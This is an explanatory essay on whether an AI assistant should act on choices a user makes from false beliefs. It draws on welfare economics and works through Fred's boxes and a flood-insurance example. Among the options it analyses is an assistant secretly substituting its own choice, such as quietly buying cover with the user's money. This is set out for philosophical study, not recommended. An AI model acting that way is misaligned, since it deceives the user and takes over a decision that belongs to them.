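# Should an AI assistant honor choices its user makes from false beliefs?

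## The problem and the terms needed to state it

People often ask for things they would not want if they knew the facts. An AI assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user, could respond to such a request by doing what the user says, pointing out the mistake, or acting on what the user would want without the mistake. Its designers need a policy for choosing among these responses. The question belongs to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human wishes or values. It has a longer history in welfare economics, the study of which outcomes leave people better off. Economists in that field have argued over whether to judge a person's good by the choices they actually make or by those they would make if their false beliefs were corrected.

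### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what goal to give a very powerful AI, describes a small version of the problem. One of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses it is in box A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper wants to help Fred and knows the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky lists six things the helper could do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open the boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A, quietly move the diamond from box B into box A, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully in future.

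The last of these is *complying*, which means carrying out the request as stated. *Informing* means giving the person the facts and leaving the choice to them. Both the advice and the opened boxes count as informing, though only the advice requires Fred to take the helper's word. *Refusing* means openly declining the request. The flamethrower fits best here, but it is an extreme case, because a helper who merely says no leaves Fred free to fetch box A himself. *Substituting* means doing something other than what Fred asked, either openly, by handing him box B, or secretly, by moving the diamond. *Overriding* covers both refusing and substituting.

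The secret move is the hard one to classify. Fred gets box A, as he asked, and the diamond too, because the helper has made his false belief true. It still counts as substituting, since the helper changed what the request would lead to without telling him. Fred also learns nothing from it and will trust his next guess just as much.

Informing does not finish the matter in the way the other responses do. Once Fred has heard where the diamond is he will ask for one box or the other, and the helper must then comply or override. (Between people, Yudkowsky thinks, a Fred who has heard the argument and still disagrees has settled it.)

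Yudkowsky argues that something has gone wrong even though Fred chose box A and got it, and he describes the problem in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. An observer could predict that he will later wish he had picked the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond and named box A only because he guessed. If he had known the answer to one simple question of fact, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred asks for his *decision* and what he wants in this further sense his *volition*, and he limits how far a helper should extend the idea beyond simple cases like this one. The four descriptions are equivalent in Fred's case but differ when chance is involved, as the flood example below will show.

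### Beliefs, basic preferences and derived preferences

A choice depends on both beliefs and preferences. Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond and believes it is there. A *basic preference* is a preference for something for its own sake, such as not losing one's savings. A *derived preference* is a preference for something because one believes it serves a basic preference. Fred's preference for box A over box B is derived. His preference for the diamond can be treated as basic here, although if he only wants to sell it, that preference is also derived, from whatever he wants the money for.

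De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a more ordinary case. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. In his account, the value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself, plus the difference the person expects it to make to the chances of other things they care about. If vaccination has no value in itself, its whole value to Miriam is the drop in flu risk she expects, multiplied by how much she minds having the flu. If she came to believe, wrongly, that the vaccine does nothing, she would no longer want the vaccination, though she would still want to avoid the flu as much as before.

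New information can change what people ask for without changing what they basically want. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* gives the example of a choice between two lottery tickets, one in each hand. Most people would be indifferent until they learned that the left ticket was the winning one, although they wanted a winning ticket all along. Similarly, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect people's preferences, reports earlier research in which inaccurate folk theories shaped students' educational preferences, and correcting the theories altered the preferences.

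In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi points out that many preferences are partly basic and partly derived, as when someone prefers one concert both for the music and for the chance of meeting friends there. He also describes how a means can become an end. For example, an engineering student takes up mathematics because it is useful and comes to find it interesting for its own sake. If the student hears in the first year that engineers no longer need the mathematics, they may drop it, but three years later the same news may make no difference.

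Fred simply has the wrong box in mind, but most beliefs come in degrees, and for those the standard tool is expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the person takes that option:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

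The formula doesn't specify which probabilities to use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, P can stand for a person's own degree of confidence, for objective chances, or for the confidence that the evidence warrants. The dispute arises because the user's probabilities and the assistant's can rank the same options differently, even when U is fixed at what the user cares about.

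### The flood-cover example

A user has an AI assistant fill in the forms for a year's home insurance. The insurer offers optional flood cover for 300. A flood would cause a loss of 60,000, which the cover would pay in full. The user thinks the chance of a flood that year is 0.1% and tells the assistant to decline the cover. The assistant puts the chance at 1%.

Assume the user is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they gain or lose, not how widely the possible results vary. Utility is then just money, and the expected loss from going without flood insurance is the probability of a flood times 60,000.

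| | At the user's 0.1% | At 0.5% | At the assistant's 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of taking the cover | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Expected cost of declining it | 60 | 300 | 600 |

Declining the flood cover saves 240 on average if the user's estimate of the risk is right, and loses 300 on average if the assistant's is. The two options cost the same when the chance of a flood is 0.5% (the 300 premium divided by the 60,000 loss), and the cover is worth buying only if the chance is higher. An error therefore affects the decision only if the estimate and the true chance are on opposite sides of 0.5%. If the true chance were 0.4%, the user's estimate would be wrong by a factor of four, but declining would still be the right choice.

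In economics, *ex ante* welfare is expected welfare calculated with the chooser's own probabilities. *Ex post* welfare is either expected welfare calculated with the probabilities the evaluator considers correct, or welfare as it turns out. Declining the cover gives the user higher ex ante welfare but, by the assistant's probabilities, lower expected ex post welfare.

Risk neutrality is a simplification, because many people would pay more than their expected loss to be rid of a risk. The National Academies, writing on flood insurance in the United States, give the example of a consumer who would pay 12 dollars to insure against a 1 in 10 chance of losing 100 dollars, an expected loss of 10. A user willing to pay the same 20% extra for flood cover would buy it if the chance of a flood were above about 0.42%. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for the cover, though this user would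 still decline it at 0.1%.

The figures are realistic enough. *What’s Your Flood Risk?*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, gives 68,000 dollars as the average payment on a claim under the federal flood insurance programme between 2016 and 2021. FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* explains that the agency marks land as a special flood hazard area if its yearly chance of flooding is 1% or more. The user's optimism is not unusual either. Resources' *Why Don’t More People Buy Flood Insurance?* discusses possible sources of such optimism, including a wish to keep one's beliefs in line with an earlier decision, such as buying a house in a risky place, and a habit of judging the danger from recent years without a flood.

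The example differs from Fred's boxes in two ways. First, Fred will find out that he was wrong as soon as he lifts the lid, but the user probably never will. If the assistant's figure is right, there is a 99% chance that no flood comes this year, and the user keeps the 300 and has nothing to regret. Fred's mistake could be described in terms of disappointment and hindsight, but the user's would nearly always lead to neither. Yudkowsky's last description still applies, because the user would have chosen differently with the correct figure. A dry year does not show who was right, either, because it has a 99.9% chance on the user's estimate and a 99% chance on the assistant's. Second, Fred's helper knows where the diamond is, whereas the assistant has only an estimate.

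The user and the assistant also agree on what is worth having, since both calculations use the same 300 and the same 60,000. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out more generally that a human and an AI with the same tastes may still decide differently if their beliefs differ. Better methods for learning what users care about would therefore not solve the problem. An assistant that knew this user's basic preferences perfectly would still have to decide what to do about the form.

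### Two standards of what is better for the user

According to the *actual-choice standard*, a person is better off with what they choose. According to the *belief-corrected standard*, they are better off with what they would choose if their relevant false beliefs were corrected.

On the actual-choice standard, the user is better off without the flood cover, because that is what the user chose. On the belief-corrected standard, if the chance of a flood really is 1%, the user is better off with the cover, because a risk-neutral person who believed that figure would pay 300 to avoid an expected loss of 600. The user reasons soundly in both cases, but from different estimates of the chance of a flood.

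Economists have stated the actual-choice standard in almost these words. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (Hausman 2012) quotes a version on which one policy is better than another for an individual if and only if the individual would choose it when given the opportunity. Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks this standard is mistaken. He argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being even when the preferences are informed and rational. If he is right, the belief-corrected standard is also an incomplete account of a person's good. Harsanyi takes the opposite view. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants drug B because he falsely believes it is the best treatment, when drug A is the one that would help. Harsanyi holds that Ron's true interests lie with the drug he would prefer if he knew the medical facts.

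The same division appears in work on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences their behavior reveals, and the preferences they would have if rational and informed. Following revealed preferences is close to the actual-choice standard, and following informed preferences is close to the belief-corrected standard, except that it also corrects bad reasoning. Gabriel also asks what an agent should do when the person directing it lacks important information. De Font-Reaulx ends his paper with such a case, which he leaves open. He asks whether an AI should facilitate someone's smoking if they value it only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health.

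### The limits of the question, and a second question beside it

The user in the flood example is a competent adult. This matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* reports, John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind for that adult's own good has to justify it, while with a child the burden of proof falls on those who object to the interference. The choice must also mainly affect the person who makes it. Suppose that the user owns the house outright and lives there alone, so that no lender, tenant or family member stands to lose from a flood. If other people lived there, their claims would count too, and an assistant might have a reason to object that had nothing to do with the user's own good.

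Finally, the mistake must be about a fact, not a value. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a person about to jump out of a window. If he believes that he will float gently to the ground, he is wrong about a fact. But if he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, any mistake he is making is about what matters. Similarly, a user who accepts the 1% figure but turns down the cover because they like risk or dislike insurers is not making a factual mistake.

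Even within these limits there are two questions, and people often run them together. One is what would be better for the user. The other is what the assistant may do about it. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it very implausible that the benefit alone could settle whether the interference is allowed. The means matter as well. In the flood example, the assistant has these options:

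| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Complying | Submits the form without flood cover |
| Informing | Tells the user that it puts the chance at 1%, gives its reasons, and leaves the decision to the user |
| Refusing | Says that it will not submit the form without flood cover |
| Substituting | Buys the cover and tells the user, or buys it and keeps quiet |

Someone can accept the belief-corrected standard, agree that the user would be 300 better off on average with the cover, and still deny that the assistant may secretly buy it with the user's money. Someone who holds the actual-choice standard can still object to the assistant complying in silence, because honesty may require it to mention the 1%, whatever one thinks about welfare. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own lives, counts correcting a misinformed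 user as such support, even when it means pushing back. *Constructive Alignment* asks for less. It holds that an AI system should at minimum not make such factual errors worse, and may help reduce them where reliable evidence is available.

The difference between the two questions is clear when the assistant has explained the 1% and the user has listened but still tells it to decline the cover. The difference is easy to miss in Fred's case, because telling him where the diamond is serves him well and hardly anyone would object.

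## Judging welfare by the choices people actually make

### Revealed preference and consumer sovereignty

Economists can observe people's choices but not their preferences, so for more than half a century they have mostly inferred preferences from choices. If Norma takes a salad when she could have had a sandwich, she has a *revealed preference* for the salad, and an economist comparing policies will count her as better off under the one that gives her the salad. This judgment about her welfare relies on *consumer sovereignty*, the principle that each person is the best judge of what makes them better off. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, write it as an axiom that, in every context, a person's choices rank the options in the same order as the person's welfare does.

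The economist Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), breaks the usual reasoning into three premises: people are the best judges of their own well-being, their judgments follow coherent and stable preferences, and those preferences guide their choices because people choose to benefit themselves. These premises are attractive because they replace a question about value with a question about behavior. It is easier to establish from evidence whether Norma would choose the salad than whether she is better off with it.

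Revealed preference also meant that economists didn't need a theory of the mind. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, dates the change to the start of the twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto removed the psychology that neoclassical economics had rested on. Economists also didn't have to say what well-being consists of, since each chooser could weigh pleasure, duty and everything else in their own way. Surveys of happiness don't have this advantage. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, and then takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness leaves out the drive, which her choice takes into account.

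A person's choices may bear on their welfare because they are evidence of the person's aims. In that case, a choice made from a false belief is poor evidence, as Fred's request for box A is poor evidence of what he wants. Alternatively, welfare may be defined by choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) take this second view in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, writing that "choices provide appropriate guidance because they are choices". Bernheim traces this view to the origins of revealed preference. If welfare is defined by choice, it is much less obvious why a false belief should disqualify a choice.

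### Three arguments for deferring to choices

People defend the actual-choice standard with at least three arguments, which are easy to run together. One is about knowledge:

1. How good an outcome is for a person depends largely on how they experience it and how much it matters to them.
2. People know this about themselves far better than anyone else does.
3. When they choose for themselves, they use this knowledge to benefit themselves.
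4. So their choices are the best available guide to what is better for them.

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, finds this argument in Mill and in the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose main argument for liberty was the ignorance of outsiders. There is some evidence for the second premise. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, cites a study of Christmas and Hanukkah presents by the economist Joel Waldfogel. Leaving sentimental value aside, Waldfogel found that people valued their own purchases 18% more per dollar spent than gifts from friends and family, so even people who know us well are worse than we are at guessing what we like.

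Another argument is about the people who would do the judging instead:

1. If a person's own choice does not settle what is better for them, someone else's judgment has to.
2. Outsiders work from general rules that may not fit the case, have less at stake, and have tastes and interests of their own.
3. They would therefore do more harm by correcting good choices than they would do good by correcting bad ones.
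4. So it is better to defer to people's choices, knowing that some of them are mistaken.

As Sunstein reports, Mill thought society's general presumptions might be wrong and, even when right, were as likely as not to be misapplied to the individual. Economists often treat a preference for spending now over saving as a failure of self-control, and Bernheim wonders whether they are just successful workaholics who believe everyone else should be more like them. Outsiders can also have a financial interest in the judgment. An insurance company, for instance, would earn money whenever its assistant concluded that a user needed more cover.

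The last argument does not depend on anyone choosing well:

1. It matters that people run their own lives, apart from how well they do it.
2. Overriding a person's choice takes some of this away, even if the result is better.
3. So there is a reason to let the choice stand whether or not it is a good one.

Bernheim expresses the first premise as the thought that my views about my life come first because it is my life. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who connects the premise with dignity, meaning a person's awareness of their own worth as a chooser. The premise could mean that being in control is part of what makes a life go well, as Ferreira suggests when he says that many people value self-determination highly. It could also mean that we owe people control over their lives, whether or not it makes them better off.

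Now suppose the user in the flood example is plainly wrong. The chance of a flood is 1%, and anyone can check it. The user knows better than anyone how bad it would be to lose 60,000, but that does not help them estimate how often the river floods. They are trying to benefit themselves, as the third premise says, but failing. Sunstein makes the general point that outsiders may know far better how a choice will turn out, especially on technical subjects. The argument from knowledge then holds only for the user's basic preferences.

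The argument about outsiders holds up better because it doesn't depend on choosers being right. It is weak against a disinterested assistant reading a figure off an official map and strong against one that earns commission. But it is an argument about whom to trust with the decision, so even if the alternative decision-maker is corrupt, it doesn't show that a user who turns down cover worth 600 for a price of 300 is better off.

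The argument from the value of choosing still applies in full when a person is wrong about floods, because it is still their life, but it supports a different conclusion. If control is part of welfare, overriding the user reduces their welfare in one respect, and someone would have to weigh that loss against the expected gain of 300. If control is something owed to people, it limits what the assistant may do. Neither version shows that the user is better off going without the cover than choosing it.

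So none of these arguments supports the actual-choice standard as an account of what is better for someone who has the facts wrong. The best argument for applying it to such a person anyway is that departing from it requires a method for identifying errors, and people are likely to misuse any such method.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Revealed preference can give inconsistent rankings even when nobody has a false belief, because people choose differently when the same options are described differently. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people and subjects choose between a certain result and a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% of 152 subjects chose it. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, 22% of 155 did. If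 consumer sovereignty holds in every context, the certain result is better than the gamble under the first description and worse under the second. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to stop deferring to some of the choices or accept gaps in the ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel accept the gaps. Roughly, they say that x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Let X be a menu of options and d the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the wording or the time of day, which may affect the choice but which the evaluator does not count as part of the options. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from that menu in those conditions. G is the set of choice situations from which the evaluator takes guidance. Then:

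x P* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

Bernheim and Rangel then use P* as the test of welfare, so x P* y means that x is better for the person than y. They also assume that G includes every finite menu at least once, so x can't count as better merely because the person never faced a choice between the two.

Ferreira illustrates the rule with Norah, who picks an apple over a Snickers bar when ordering a week ahead but takes the Snickers when she can eat it immediately. The example comes from an experiment in which between 62% and 82% of the people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one on the day, depending on how hungry they were. Suppose there is also a rice cake, and Norah chooses as follows:

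| Menu | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Snickers | Apple | Snickers |
| Apple, rice cake | Apple | Apple |
| Snickers, rice cake | Snickers | Snickers |
| All three | Apple | Snickers |

Norah never takes the rice cake when the apple or the Snickers is available, so both rank above the rice cake. The rule leaves the apple and the Snickers unranked, because she picks the apple when she orders in advance but the Snickers when she chooses on the spot.

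Norah's choices can't show whether she thinks more clearly a week ahead. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict and point out that someone could argue the opposite, that people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment and over-intellectualize it from a distance. The rule can still establish that swapping the rice cake for either of the others would make Norah better off. It can also set limits on how much something is worth to someone. If Norman's price for his two football tickets varies with how a buyer asks, but always lies between 50 and 60 dollars, Bernheim concludes that having and using them is worth between 50 and 60 dollars to him.

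The rule can leave two options unranked even when the framing stays the same. Suppose a person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from all three. Then a ranks above b and b above c, but a and c are unranked because the person has chosen each when the other was available. But the rule never produces a circle in which a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a. Bernheim reports a theorem that P* is the only relation meeting three conditions: it has no circles, it ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it never implies that the person could have done better than an option they chose from a menu in G.

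The last of these conditions means that the rule can't overrule any choice in G. If the user declines flood cover however the form is worded, and those choices are all in G, the rule ranks going without cover above having it, whether or not the river floods. Ferreira mentions another problem: the rule tends to rank fewer pairs as observations accumulate, since each new choice can contradict an old one. Both problems make it important which choices go into G.

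### Leaving out choices made from a misunderstanding

Bernheim later proposed deciding which choices belong in G by distinguishing *direct judgments*, which express basic preferences, from *indirect judgments*, which express derived ones. In his main example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. Bernheim would accept her judgment about fruit but exclude her judgment about the boxes from G because it rests on a false memory.

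Bernheim thinks the research on human error counts only against indirect judgments, which are about how to get what one ultimately cares about. An economist who objects to someone's ultimate aims, he says, just has a different opinion about what makes a good life. Sunstein doubts that this distinction protects many choices from correction, because even an apple is rarely an ultimate aim and he thinks nearly all the judgments that matter to regulators are indirect. Bernheim partly agrees, accepting that Norma may want the apple only for how it will make her feel. But anyone who has eaten apples and pears knows what eating them is like, so her choice between open boxes is indirect and still well informed. On his view, only badly informed indirect judgments should be set aside, and the evidence shows those in limited areas of life.

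The proposal needs a definition of a mistake, and the obvious one is circular. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then work out the true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim's definition has two parts, and neither mentions true preferences:

1. The choice rests on a picture of the options and their outcomes that is inconsistent with the information available to the person. He calls this *characterization failure*; in plainer words, it is a misunderstanding of the options.
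2. There is another available option that the person would choose instead in a setting without the misunderstanding.

An observer can test the first part by asking factual questions. If Norma says the yellow box contains bananas, she has misunderstood her options. The second part concerns the choice she makes after looking in the boxes again, which the observer can see or at least predict. The observer doesn't have to know what she really wants, or even that she expected bananas, only that she had forgotten the pears and would have taken the red box if she had remembered.

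The second part is necessary because people can choose well for the wrong reason. If Norma happened to prefer pears to apples, she would have chosen well despite misunderstanding the boxes. Regret alone doesn't show a mistake either. If she opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may only have changed her mind, but if she says she forgot about the pears, she has identified an error.

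### Is a wrong probability a misunderstanding of the option?

Norma was wrong about what was in a box, but the user is wrong about a chance, which Bernheim covers with another example. Norma has just taken a physics test and would pay 60 dollars for a security that pays 100 if she passes. Nobody knows her real chance of passing, so her estimate can't be checked against it. But suppose she says she has passed 70% of her past science tests when she has passed 90%, and would pay 80 dollars once reminded. If further questions turn up no other errors, her welfare should be judged by the 80 dollars rather than the 60. Turning the security down at a price of 70 would then cost her 10 dollars by her own corrected valuation.

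The flood cover can work the same way. Suppose the insurer sent the user a letter giving the chance of a flood as 1%, and the user remembers it as 0.1%. If they would buy the cover after rereading the letter, declining it is a mistake that costs them 300 on average. If the chance in the letter had been 0.4%, which is below the break-even point of 0.5%, they would still decline after rereading it, so they would have misunderstood the option without making a mistake.

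Suppose there was no letter. The user asked the neighbors, heard that nobody remembered a flood, and reasonably settled on a low figure, while the assistant's 1% estimate comes from a model the user has never seen. The user's picture of the option is consistent with all the information available to them. On a strict reading of the definition, the user has not misunderstood the option, so the choice stays in G and declining the cover ranks above buying it, even though a flood is ten times as likely as the user thinks. Fred's choice would also stay in G if he knew nothing about the boxes and was aware that he was guessing.

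This result is strange if we are asking what would be better for the user, because the flood is equally likely with or without a letter. Bernheim also uses looser wording, for example when he describes faulty choices as resting on incorrect understandings of how options lead to outcomes. On that wording, any wrong probability could count, and the exception comes close to the belief-corrected standard. The strict wording is much easier to apply, however, because an evaluator can check whether someone has misread a letter without claiming to know the true chance of a flood.

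The definition also depends on what counts as "available" information. A public flood map that the user has never opened may or may not count. But once the assistant has explained the 1% and where it comes from, the information is available on any reading. Bernheim and Rangel treat the options themselves as depending partly on what the chooser has been able to learn about them, so the decision after the explanation is a new one. The definition would not justify setting that decision aside if the user understood the explanation and had reasons for doubting the model, but it might if they confused 1% with 0.1% again.

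### Sugden's objection

Sugden, an economist, thinks this approach depends on a bad picture of the mind. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argued that economists who correct people's choices imagine an *inner rational agent*, a consistent chooser trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Removing the errors is supposed to reveal the agent's true preferences. He sees no evidence that such an agent exists. Psychologists can explain why the same person chooses differently in different settings without calling any of the choices an error. In his view, people's sense of what matters to them shifts with the setting just as their choices do, so there may be no stable preferences to recover.

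Bernheim replied in 2021, alongside other comments on the book. He agreed with much of the criticism of other economists but denied that it applied to him. As Sugden summarizes the reply, Bernheim's concept of error covers only matters of fact or logic, not direct judgments. He also doesn't need to assume a consistent chooser inside the person, since his rule leaves conflicting choices unranked when neither rests on a misunderstanding. He had already written in 2016 that true preferences are a fiction, and that people form an overall judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question.

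Sugden accepts that the gaps in the ranking involve no inner agent and that there may be nothing wrong with correcting Norma's mistake about the boxes. But he disputes Bernheim's main practical application, an experiment on compound interest that Bernheim ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. In one example, the first investment puts 10 dollars at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the second pays 24 dollars after 15 days. They are worth the same, apart from rounding, but many people value them differently. If a person also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers set aside their valuation of the first investment and treat their valuation of the second as correct.

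Sugden replies that a final payout and a rate of return are like two languages for describing one investment, and neither is the correct one. The researchers assume that people first work out the payout and then decide how much they mind waiting for it. Someone with no training in finance may not do this, and then has no belief about the payout to correct. Sugden also rejects the inference that someone who fails a mathematics test has made a mistake in an everyday decision, and he calls it elitist.

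Bernheim replied that he assumes only that people care about how much they pay now and how much they get later. He also suggested a way to tell which description is the clear one. Someone who sees only the daily rate might pay to learn the final payout, while someone who sees the payout might pay nothing to learn the rate. This is a good answer where people would behave that way. It doesn't show that a choice based on the payout is free of other influences, but Bernheim doesn't claim that it is.

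How far the objection applies to the flood cover depends on what the user is thinking. If they say "the chance is one in a thousand, so it isn't worth 300", they have stated a belief and a reason, as in the case of Norma's boxes. A user who just says "we don't need that" may never have thought of a number. The assistant could calculate that declining makes sense only if the chance is below 0.5% and conclude that the user believes something like that, but it would be inventing the belief it wants to correct.

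Sugden's alternative is to stop ranking outcomes and value *opportunity*, the range of options open to a person. He compares it to choosing a pension at 30. You can tell that a bigger pension is better without knowing whether at 70 you will want to spend it on a cruise or on care. By this measure, an assistant that refuses to submit the form without flood cover makes the user's position worse if it takes away the chance to decline, while explaining the risk removes no options. But this measure doesn't show whether the user would be better off with or without the cover. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, adds that it ranks two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other and more, so it leaves other pairs unranked.

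Sugden does allow for correcting errors, provided that the people who make them acknowledge them. In one of his examples, most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew an insurance policy, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes companies display the important clauses. But car buyers who have seen the fuel costs and think they took them into account don't believe they are making an error, so on his view nobody can justify fuel-economy rules to them as a correction of one.

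### Which choices deserve deference?

Thoma approaches the dispute from the side of people who want to avoid paternalism, and asks whether economists can judge a policy's effects on people by their own views of what is good for them, even though their choices are inconsistent. Appealing to hidden preferences leads to a dilemma. If these preferences are supposed to be real states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible. If they are only what the person would want in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what the person cares about now. For example, Thoma says, if she would lose all desire to read and learn once she knew everything publicly available, we couldn't infer from that whether reading is good for her today.

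Thoma proposes starting from people's desires about the features of the options, such as how tasty, healthy or cheap a snack is. People build an overall preference from these desires when they choose, and they can build it badly by their own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie for a worse snack because she thinks the pie contains meat. Where a person's desires are too vague to rank the options, Thoma would leave them unranked. She thinks that Bernheim's approach, interpreted this way, survives the objection about the inner agent. She adds that the burden of proof for calling a choice a mistake should be high, and that evidence of a mistake is hard to get "short of talking to the agent". This is a serious obstacle for an economist who has only a table of purchases, but an assistant is usually already talking to the person.

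She ends with a doubt about her own position. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, why not defer to them when they are wrong about how to get it? The answer depends on why we defer. If we defer because people are experts on their own aims, we can reply that they often aren't experts on the means. That reply fails if we defer because we value people running their own lives, since choosing the means is a large part of running a life. The distinction between direct and indirect judgments is therefore more useful for identifying where a person's welfare lies than for deciding when others may interfere.

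Ferreira thinks that respecting a person's sovereignty means respecting the choices they want others to respect, which may not be all of them. He therefore proposes asking people, at the time of the evaluation, whether they would want themselves to make the same choice again. If Norah says she would want to take the Snickers again but not the apple, the Snickers ranks higher for her at that time. The question is worth asking because, in a survey of 929 people that he cites, what people expected to do differed from what they would want themselves to do in 28% of about 7,300 pairs of answers to hypothetical choices.

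Confirmation works well for a smoker who wants to quit, or for someone who regrets buying the cheaper travel insurance. It works less well when the person still holds the false belief. A user who believes the 0.1% figure will say they would decline the flood cover again, and that answer will be no better informed than the original choice. Ferreira recognizes that such reports are unreliable when people have false or incomplete information, and he recommends asking them under favorable conditions, which can include giving them the relevant facts and impartial expert advice. The assistant would therefore have to tell the user about the 1% figure before asking.

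## Judging welfare by choices corrected for false beliefs

### The argument from false belief

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Hills points out in *Why Prefer a System of Desires* that the false belief may explain why the man drinks the petrol, but it gives him no reason to drink it. Nothing is wrong with his desire for gin, but he is mistaken about what will satisfy it.

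Williams was writing about reasons for action, but the case also counts against the actual-choice standard. The man prefers this drink to none, gets it, and is poisoned, so getting what he prefers leaves him worse off. In 2009 Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued on similar grounds that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) cites their paper for cases in which people prefer a harmful option because they mistakenly believe it will benefit them.

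The economist Johansson-Stenman accepts this conclusion in *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed* (2002). He writes that people may choose things because they are good, but "they are not good because they are chosen". Bernheim and Rangel hold nearly the reverse view, that choices deserve deference because they are choices. Bernheim would also disregard the petrol drinker's choice, since the man misunderstands his options, but he would treat it as an exception to a rule of deference. Johansson-Stenman thinks choices matter mainly for what they reveal about welfare.

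Fumagalli credits the philosopher Chris Heathwood with a reply that defends actual preferences. The petrol drinker also has a strong actual preference not to be poisoned. Giving him the petrol satisfies a weak preference but frustrates a much stronger one, so he is worse off by his actual preferences taken together. In the flood example, the user prefers to decline the cover but also prefers not to lose money. If the chance of a flood is 1%, declining costs them 300 on average.

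This reply gives the right answer without relying on what anyone would want in imaginary circumstances. But it gives up the actual-choice standard, because an observer can't tell from the choice alone whether it made the person better off. The observer also has to know what is in the bottle, or how often the river floods, to work out which of the person's preferences the choice frustrates. In cases like these, the reply gives the same answer as the belief-corrected standard.

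A person's preferences can differ from what is good for them even after their false beliefs are corrected. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, points out that someone may prefer to suffer a harm in another person's place without being irrational or misinformed. A user who turns down flood cover to give the 300 it would cost to a sister might do so whatever they believed about the risk. The belief-corrected standard is therefore a guide to someone's own good only when they are trying to pursue their own good.

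### Choices as evidence

Hausman and McPherson still let economists use preferences, but on the weaker claim that preferences are evidence of welfare. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, they say that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Hersch (2015), in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?*, lists the assumptions behind Hausman's version of this claim, including that people have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives.

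If a user declines the flood cover believing that the chance of losing 60,000 is one in a thousand, the choice shows that they wouldn't pay 300 to remove a risk of that size. If the assistant is right, the cover would remove a risk ten times as large, and the choice is very little evidence of what they would pay for that.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson need to do more to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best evidence available. This problem is less serious for an assistant whose user has just mentioned the 0.1%, because the assistant can see which part of the evidence to distrust.

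Johansson-Stenman describes a case in which willingness to pay is plainly bad evidence. The public water supply in an area contains enough radon to increase the risk of lung cancer, but the residents have never heard of the link and would pay almost nothing to reduce the radon. Once they learn about it, they would pay much more. Reducing the radon would lower their risk by the same amount whether or not they knew about the link, so the expected benefit is the same in both cases. A policy based on their earlier preferences would leave them exposed for no good reason.

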